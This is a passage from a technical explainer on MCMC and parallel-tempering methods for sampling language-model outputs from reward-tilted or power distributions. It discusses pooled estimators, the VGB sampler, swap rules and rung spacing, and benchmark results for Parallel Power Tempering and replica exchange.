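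They then pooled the rest by a method from computational chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. Let s_j be the share of the pooled texts that come from λ_j. Each text receives the weight

w(y) = 1 / [Σ s_j exp(λ_j r(y)) / Z_j], summed over all values λ_j

which is the ratio of its base-model probability to its probability in the pool. The average weight of the texts with a given property, counting all others as zero, estimates how often the base model produces that property. The constants come from the same pool, since

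Z_k = average of w(y) exp(λ_k r(y)) over the pooled texts

for every k. Each weight depends on all the constants, so a program solves these equations together.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues combined about 7 million texts, including 200,000 sampled directly from the model. The pooled estimates reached densities orders of magnitude smaller than about 4 million direct samples could measure, with roughly the same number of generated tokens. The tails remained uncertain. When they doubled the number of steps, a few of the estimates there changed by nearly their full value.

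Strongly tilted chains, those with a large λ, also often got stuck on a single extreme text. Chains tilted towards a high readability score ended in long repetitions. In one text, the model invented a character named Trurururu and then repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Capping the score at 15 helped because it removed the reward for even more extreme text.

Pooling assumes that the samples at each λ represent their target, and it cannot make up for a family missing from the samples. In the failing example, if every run missed B, the pooled estimate of Z at λ = 80 would be about a tenth of its true value. The Gelman–Rubin statistic would not reveal the problem, because all the chains would agree. It can also fail to detect chains trapped in different families if their scores happen to be similar.

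### Information that a ladder lacks

Starting with an example of a rare family can keep it from disappearing. Lee and Santana-Gijzen assume they are given a starting point in every mode. Their ladder runs in the opposite direction from ordinary tempering, towards distributions concentrated around those points. On the most concentrated rung, the chain can jump from one starting point to another. On the way back to the target, it spreads out within the mode it has reached. The algorithm estimates a weight for every mode on every rung so that no mode becomes too rare along the way.

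Lee and Santana-Gijzen prove a polynomial bound on the time this takes. The bound requires that the chain mixes quickly within each mode and that, on every rung, each starting point's mode holds a substantial part of the probability near that point. In the failing example, a single text from B could supply what ordinary tempering lacks if it meets these conditions. But the method cannot find a family unless someone has supplied a text from it, and its authors do not yet recommend it for practical use.

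Another kind of information is the value of an unfinished text, or prefix, which is the average of exp(λ r(y)) over its completions. Sampling the target token by token requires these values. Researchers can train a neural network to estimate them, but small errors add up over a long text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. The correct sampler writes a and b with equal probability at every position, but the estimates are too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest token is a. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, sampling with these estimates gives a distribution whose total variation distance from the target is about 0.55.

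Their remedy is a sampler called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. Write V(prefix) for the estimated value. At each step, the sampler stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- adding a token v, with weight p(v | prefix) × V(prefix followed by v);
- deleting the last token, with weight V(prefix).

The sampler can only add to an empty text and can only delete from a complete one. For complete texts, it uses the true exp(λ r(y)) instead of an estimate.

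These moves form a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. Each link joins a prefix to the prefix one token shorter. Multiplying the weights above by the probability of the current prefix gives the link a weight of p(longer prefix) × V(longer prefix). In the long run, the walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete text has only one link, with weight p(y) exp(λ r(y)), so the walk visits complete texts in exactly the target proportions. Errors in the values of unfinished texts affect only how fast the walk reaches those proportions.

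In the two-decision example at λ = 10, a walk with exact values takes about 32 steps on average to go from yes-yes to no-no, the same as the tempered chain. It deletes both decisions and writes new ones, passing through "yes", the empty text and "no", so it never needs to accept a mixed text with reward 0. An unfinished text has a high value if it has good completions, even if most of its completions are poor.

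Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, a walk on texts of H tokens needs about

H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The walk then ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and such texts are within total variation distance δ of the target. Repeating the walk until it ends at a complete text raises the total to about H³ steps, though a modified version needs only about H². A step changes a single token, but the sampler may have to estimate a value for every token in the vocabulary to choose it.

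The number of steps does not depend directly on λ, but a strong tilt makes the values harder to estimate. Suppose that, in the failing example, half of all base-model texts start with the same word as the texts in B, and none of the texts in A do. At λ = 80, the true value of that word is about 10²⁷, almost entirely because of B. An estimate based only on completions outside B would be close to 1, so the guarantee would be useless. The network has to learn about B from another source, such as example solutions or similar prompts.

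A second theorem allows larger errors on some prefixes if the ratios between estimated and true values are close to 1 on average under the target. Its guarantee is much weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the target's probability, the sampler produces a text at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times as often as it should. With 200 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the sampler could still produce a typical text only 1/384,000 as often as it should. The number of steps also grows as H⁵ instead of H².

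The experiments used rules that a text either satisfies or breaks. In one experiment, the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with a sampler that uses the same values but never deletes a token. The error in the distribution of text lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the other sampler, with standard errors of about 8 and 7. VGB did slightly worse on the types of data in the test cases, but the difference was within the margin of error. To save time, the program stopped at the first complete text, which the theorems do not cover and which can bias the samples.

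## Do several chains run in parallel do better than one?

Running many chains from different starting texts makes it more likely that at least one of them finds each mode. The chains can run independently, or they can exchange texts, as in parallel tempering, which runs one chain at each level of tempering.

### Independent chains and their wrong weights

Suppose that family A has base probability 0.009 and reward 0.89, family B has base probability 0.001 and reward 1, and all other texts have reward 0. At λ = 20, B's higher reward makes up for its rarity, so the target gives each family half of its probability. If every proposal is a whole new text from the base model, a chain finds A first nine times out of ten. It then crosses from either family to the other about once in 1,000 steps.

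A single short run misses B about 90% of the time, while ten independent runs all miss it only about 35% of the time. But the pooled texts from these runs give the families the wrong weights. After t steps in good text, the expected share of chains in A is

50% + 40% × 0.998ᵗ

so the pooled sample stays near nine to one, however many chains there are, until single chains have had time to cross. A thousand chains that each run for 128 steps after finding a good text would put the share of A at about 85%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. One chain of 128,000 steps makes the same number of proposals and would give about 50%, with a standard error of about four points. Adding chains reduces the random error but leaves the bias from the starting texts in place.

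Correcting the weights afterwards would require the total target probability of each family. A chain that stays in A compares only texts within A, so it gives no information about these totals. Independent annealed chains have a similar fault, because the share of chains that ends in each family reflects the value of λ at which they stopped crossing between families.

### The swap rule

Parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, swaps texts between chains. Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced an early form in 1986 to simulate disordered magnets. Each of K replicas runs at its own value of λ, which rises from the first replica to the last. Most steps change the text of one replica in the usual way. Occasionally, the program proposes swapping the current texts of two neighbouring replicas.

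Let x be the text on the lower rung and y the text on the higher one. The replicas jointly target the product of their separate distributions, so the Metropolis–Hastings ratio for the exchange is

[π_low(y) π_high(x)] / [π_low(x) π_high(y)]

The proposal terms cancel because a second exchange undoes the first. The base probabilities p(x) and p(y) each appear once above the line and once below, and so do the two normalising constants. The exponentials leave

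A = min{1, exp((λ_high − λ_low)(r(x) − r(y)))}

Suppose the rungs are 2 apart, the text on the lower rung has reward 0.4 and the text on the higher rung has reward 1.0. The program then accepts the swap with probability exp(2 × (0.4 − 1.0)) = exp(−1.2), or about 0.30. If the rewards were reversed, it would always accept. Better texts tend to move up, but the rule must sometimes move them down, because otherwise the program would be hill climbing instead of sampling from the target distributions.

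Unlike simulated tempering, parallel tempering needs no estimates of the normalising constants. A swap also needs no further calls to the language model if the program has stored each text's reward. However, all K chains have to run, and only the texts on the top rung follow the intended distribution.

A ladder with only two rungs can add nothing to a single chain. If the lower replica is at λ = 0 and draws a fresh text from the base model before each swap, the swap is accepted with probability min{1, exp(λ_high(r(fresh text) − r(current text)))}. A single chain that proposes whole texts from the base model has the same acceptance rule, so it could make the same moves without a ladder. At λ = 50, such a chain would replace a text of reward 0.9 with a fresh one of reward 0.3 only about once in 10 trillion attempts. The benefit of parallel tempering comes from the middle rungs, where a fresh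 text can improve in stages before a swap with the top replica is proposed.

### Modes that no replica has found

A swap exchanges two texts but never creates, copies or alters one. If three of four replicas start in family A and one starts in B, swaps alone can't change those numbers. Suppose both families have reward 1 and equal target probability, and no replica ever crosses between them. The program accepts every swap, and the text from B spends a quarter of its time on each rung. The samples from the top rung are then 25% B instead of the correct 50%. B's share still depends on the starting texts, and it becomes correct only if replicas on at least one rung can cross between A and B.

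Swaps also cannot pass along a text from a mode that no replica has found. In the example where simulated tempering failed because family B had base probability 10⁻⁸, ten replicas running for 10,000 steps each have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a text from B. If one did, that text would have a higher reward than any text in A, so a single upward sweep of swaps would carry it to the most strongly tilted replica.

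### How far apart should the rungs be?

If neighbouring rungs are far apart, their texts have such different rewards that the program rejects nearly every swap. If they are close together, climbing the ladder takes many swaps and requires many replicas. Theodoropoulos and colleagues approximate the exponent in the swap rule by a normal distribution, which gives an average acceptance rate of

2Φ(−d/√2)

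with Φ again the standard normal probability. The distance d is the integral of σ(λ) between the two rungs, and σ(λ) is the standard deviation of the reward under the target at λ. With σ = 0.1 throughout, the program accepts about 48% of swaps between rungs 10 apart and 0.5% between rungs 40 apart. The first figure is lower than the 62% for simulated tempering because two texts have to suit their new rungs.

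A text must cross every gap to travel between the bottom and top of the ladder, so one wide gap slows movement along the whole ladder. Under the normal approximation, the lowest acceptance rate is highest when all the rates are equal. The rungs should therefore be closest where the reward varies most. In the earlier example, with two families of good texts that each have base probability 0.001 and reward 1, and ordinary texts that have reward 0, this is around λ = 6.2, where the target probability is split equally between good and ordinary texts.

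For the power distribution, spacing the powers at equal ratios gives equal acceptance rates if the standard deviation of log p falls in proportion to 1/α. Five rungs from 1 to 4 would then be at 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 4. Theodoropoulos and colleagues start from such a ladder and adjust it until the measured rates are about equal. In their tests on MATH500 and HumanEval with five replicas, the adjusted ladder gave the most accurate answers, equal ratios came next, and random spacing made the results on HumanEval worse. A reward ladder that begins at λ = 0 can't use equal ratios, but the same adjustment works.

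More replicas are not always better when computing power is limited, because the same processors could run several short ladders instead of one long one. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, derive the number of replicas that gives the most round trips in total:

K* = [2 + 3Λ + √(9Λ² + 20Λ + 4)] / 4

Here Λ is roughly the sum of the rejection rates over all neighbouring pairs. If that sum is 2.4, for example, K* is about 4.9.

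### In what order should the replicas swap?

A round trip takes a text's place in the ladder from the bottom rung to the top and back. Its expected length depends on the order of the swaps. In an ordered sweep, the program proposes a swap between rungs 1 and 2, then between 2 and 3, and so on up the ladder. In the alternating scheme, it proposes swaps for the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on in one round, and for (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on in the next. If every pair accepts with the same probability a, whatever happened before, the expected numbers are

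ordered sweeps: K × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − a)/a]

alternating rounds: 2K × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − a)/a]

With K = 4 and a = 0.5, a round trip takes 16 ordered sweeps or 32 alternating rounds. A text climbs for 7 of the 16 sweeps and descends for 9, because it can climb several rungs in one sweep but descend only one.

Both schemes propose 48 swaps in this example, but they differ in the work done between swaps. Every replica revises its text before each sweep or round, and for language models these revisions take far longer than the swaps. The alternating scheme becomes faster when there are many replicas, because all the swaps in a round can happen at the same time. Theodoropoulos and colleagues compared the two schemes on three models and five benchmarks, with the same number of rounds, and ordered sweeps gave higher accuracy in all 15 cases. With Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, ordered sweeps scored 78.3%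 and the alternating scheme scored 75.7%.

### Tests on targets that can be calculated

Accuracy on mathematics problems is weak evidence of whether a sampler gives the modes their correct weights. Liang and colleagues tested this more directly on targets other than text. They combined parallel tempering with a sampler that uses gradients to change many variables in one step. One target was a grid of 101 by 101 points with 8 or 16 separate peaks, small enough to calculate its probabilities exactly.

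For eight peaks with heavy tails, parallel tempering had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.007 from the target, compared with 0.020 to 0.031 for three single-chain samplers. For eight bell-shaped peaks, its advantage almost disappeared, at 0.0062 compared with 0.0066 for the best of the three. Liang and colleagues also started their chains in the most likely mode of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that assigns probabilities to binary images. The tempered sampler approached the reference distribution faster than the others.

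Their swap rule is unusual because it uses each replica's previous state as well as its current one. The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, which would accept every swap; presumably they meant the smaller. These results support the idea that swaps help chains leave their starting mode, but a grid with 10,201 points is much easier to search than text.

Rungs can also differ in how much random corruption they apply, instead of in temperature or reward coefficient. Jung, Marra and Kuželka (2026) use such a ladder for graphs and molecules in *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*. They chose it for models that are still being trained, because a temperature ladder that suits a model early in training may stop working as the model changes.

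### Parallel Power Tempering

Theodoropoulos and colleagues brought parallel tempering to language models in September 2026 with Parallel Power Tempering. Its ladder consists of power distributions with rising α. Each replica runs Karan and Du's block-by-block sampler at its own α, but without the truncation fault. After each round of revisions, the program makes one ordered sweep of swaps. It completes 5 to 20 rounds per block, depending on the benchmark, and at the end returns the text on the top rung.

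With r = log p and λ = α − 1, the reward rule turns into the swap rule for this ladder:

A = min{1, exp((α_high − α_low)(log p(x) − log p(y)))}

If the powers differ by 0.2 and the text on the lower rung is worse by 5 units of log-probability, the program accepts the swap with probability exp(−1), or 37%. If the text is worse by 30 units, the probability falls to 0.25%. Log-probabilities of long texts often differ by tens of units, so neighbouring rungs need similar powers.

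The table shows the ladders and the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B, averaged over five runs. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, and LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from recent contests. The reinforcement learning column shows results for a version of the model trained with GRPO, a standard method that rewards correct answers.

| Benchmark | Values of α | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's sampler | Reinforcement learning | Parallel Power Tempering |
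|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.35, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15, 1.3, 1.5 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 | 84.9 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K | 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| AIME | 1.8, 1.95, 2.15, 2.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 48.1 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 58.4 |

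The pattern was the same with Qwen3-4B, where the tempered sampler's largest lead over the next-best method was on AIME, at 78.3% to 73.3%. The tempered sampler was usually ahead on four older models too, with exceptions. With Qwen2.5-7B on LiveCodeBench, it scored 9.3%, while plain low-temperature sampling scored 15.1%.

The most striking results came from Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.9% on GPQA Diamond, from 82.3% to 93.3% on AIME, and from 81.9% to 84.9% on LiveCodeBench. Theodoropoulos and colleagues describe this as comparable to frontier models, and the AIME score does equal the one they list for Claude Opus 4.5. But they took the scores for that model and for GLM 4.7 from other reports, which may have used different prompts, length limits and grading, and newer models had surpassed both by then. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, 85.9% to 85.4%, is one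 question out of 198.

Running the replicas in parallel increases memory use more than running time. On LiveCodeBench, four replicas of Qwen3-8B needed 3.21 GiB for stored intermediate results, compared with 0.86 GiB for one chain. Revising the texts took 37.2 seconds per problem instead of 36.1, and all the swaps together took 0.04 seconds. The time barely rose because a single chain leaves most of a graphics processor idle. The number of generated tokens still grows with the number of replicas, so on a busy processor four replicas would take closer to four times as long. With three replicas of Qwen3.5-9B, the time rose by 72%.

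### Do the swaps cause the improvement?

On MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, slightly more than half of the gain over Karan and Du's sampler comes from repairing its truncation fault. A single chain scored 82.2% without the repair and 85.3% with it, and adding replicas and swaps raised the score to 88.0%.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also ran controls at equal compute, including a single repaired chain with extra revisions and the same ladder with all swaps turned off. They also drew independent samples from the base model and kept the one with the highest probability or took a majority vote over the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

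| Model and benchmark | Tempering with swaps | Longer single chain | Ladder without swaps | Likeliest independent sample | Vote over independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | 53.6 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 78.3 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 90.3 |
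| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 60.1 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 78.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 72.8 | 78.6 |

On MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, the longer chain generated about 131,000 tokens per problem, compared with 89,000 for the tempered sampler, yet the extra revisions raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.6%. The best evidence that swaps matter comes from the comparison without swaps, which keeps the replicas, the powers and the number of revisions the same. Swaps improved the top rung's answers by 0.7 to 4.0 points in that comparison.

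The differences are consistent, but each one is less certain on its own. The three-point lead over the longer chain on AIME with Qwen3-8B is about two problems out of 60, and the one-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about two questions. The 2.4-point lead on MATH500 is 12 problems and is more reliable, since the tempered sampler's score there varied by only about 0.6 points between runs.

A user who only wants the right answer might still prefer the vote. For the same number of tokens, a vote over independent samples matched or beat the tempered sampler's single answer in five of the six settings. Voting among the tempered replicas did better than voting over independent samples on GPQA Diamond and AIME, but slightly worse on MATH500. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, for example, it scored 81.7% against 78.6%. Voting isn't possible for essays or most programs, because two good answers are seldom identical.

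With Qwen3-8B on MATH500, turning on swaps raised the accuracy of the vote from 87.4% to 90.0%. Exchanging two texts leaves the set of texts the same, so a swap alone can't change the vote except through a tie-break. The benefit must therefore come from the revisions that replicas make after a swap, when each text continues at a different α.

These runs were probably too short to sample accurately from the power distribution. On MATH500, the sampler makes 20 sweeps with four replicas, and with Qwen3-8B it accepted about 20% of the swaps. By the round-trip formula, a full trip would take about 52 sweeps, and the trip up alone would take about 25. The lowest rung on MATH500 is also quite sharp, at α = 2.35 compared with 2.9 at the top. Lowering a text's log-probability by 10 divides its target probability by e²⁹ at the top and by e²³·⁵ at the bottom. The lower replicas explore somewhat more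 freely, but they are far from the base model at α = 1, where a fresh text can always replace the current one.

The experiments therefore show that swaps improve a short search for good answers. They do not show that the top rung gives different approaches their correct weights. The doubts about the power distribution as a target also apply here. The experiments also do not test an external reward. The swap rule would be the same, but a reward model's scores could differ widely between ordinary and excellent texts, and a large λ might require many more than four replicas.

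### Replicas that hold texts of different lengths

He and colleagues keep α or the reward coefficient the same on every rung and vary the length of the text instead. The first rung holds one chunk of up to 192 tokens, the second holds two chunks, and so on up to a complete text. To swap a short text x with a text y that is one chunk longer, the program removes the last chunk of y and has a language model write a new chunk for x. The extended x moves up a rung and the shortened y moves down.

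If the base model writes the new chunk, its probabilities cancel from the rule for a reward-tilted target, leaving

A = min{1, exp(λ × [reward gained by extending x − reward lost by shortening y])}

Suppose λ = 5, the new chunk raises the reward of x by 0.1, and removing the last chunk of y lowers its reward by 0.3. The program accepts both changes together with probability exp(5 × (0.1 − 0.3)) = exp(−1), or about 37%. The acceptance rule includes a correction for chunks written at a lower temperature or by another model.

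This ladder addresses the problem of early decisions. New openings enter at the shortest rung, and only those that extend well reach the longer ones, so a new approach doesn't have to compete immediately with a finished answer the chain has already improved. He and colleagues contrast this with a single chain, which seldom accepts a rewrite of a large part of its text. But long answers develop slowly. The program alternates between two sets of neighbouring pairs, so a text gains at most one chunk per round. A new opening needs at least 15 more rounds to grow from one chunk to 16, and the experiments used 30 rounds.

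On MATH500 with α = 4, replica exchange scored 74.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 68.5% for low-temperature sampling and 77.0% for sequential Monte Carlo at the same budget. It also improved faster with added computation than Karan and Du's sampler. But He et al. built on Karan and Du's code, so the truncation fault may explain part of that difference. Best-of-n, which kept the most likely complete text, outperformed replica exchange.

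Replica exchange did better than sequential Monte Carlo when the aim was to find at least one correct answer among several samples. Its first sample was often worse, but its chance of success rose faster as the number of samples grew and eventually overtook that of sequential Monte Carlo. This suggests that the exchanges preserve more varied solutions, whereas sequential Monte Carlo tends to fill its population with copies of a few.

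He and colleagues also added a reward to the power distribution. The reward of a chunk was minus the average entropy of its next-token probabilities, so the tilt favoured chunks the model wrote with confidence. The table shows the accuracy of replica exchange on MATH500 as λ increased.

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 100 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.6 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 76.9 |
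| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 69.3 |

These coefficients are large even for a reward that varies little. At λ = 500, a 0.01 increase in a chunk's average entropy cuts its weight to less than 1% of what it would otherwise be. He and colleagues suggest that the strongest tilt lowers accuracy because the program accepts fewer exchanges when the target differs greatly from the proposals. That would fit the theory, but accuracy falls from its best score by only 0.5 points for one model and 1.1 for the other, or about three and six problems. Confidence may also be a poor guide to correctness when it is weighted so heavily.

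Of these language-model experiments, this is the closest to parallel tempering with a strong external reward, but it avoids one of the main difficulties because entropy can be computed for every chunk. A program that checks the final answer can't score a text until it is finished. With such a checker, the shorter replicas would have no reward to guide them unless someone trained a network to estimate how well each unfinished text is likely to turn out.
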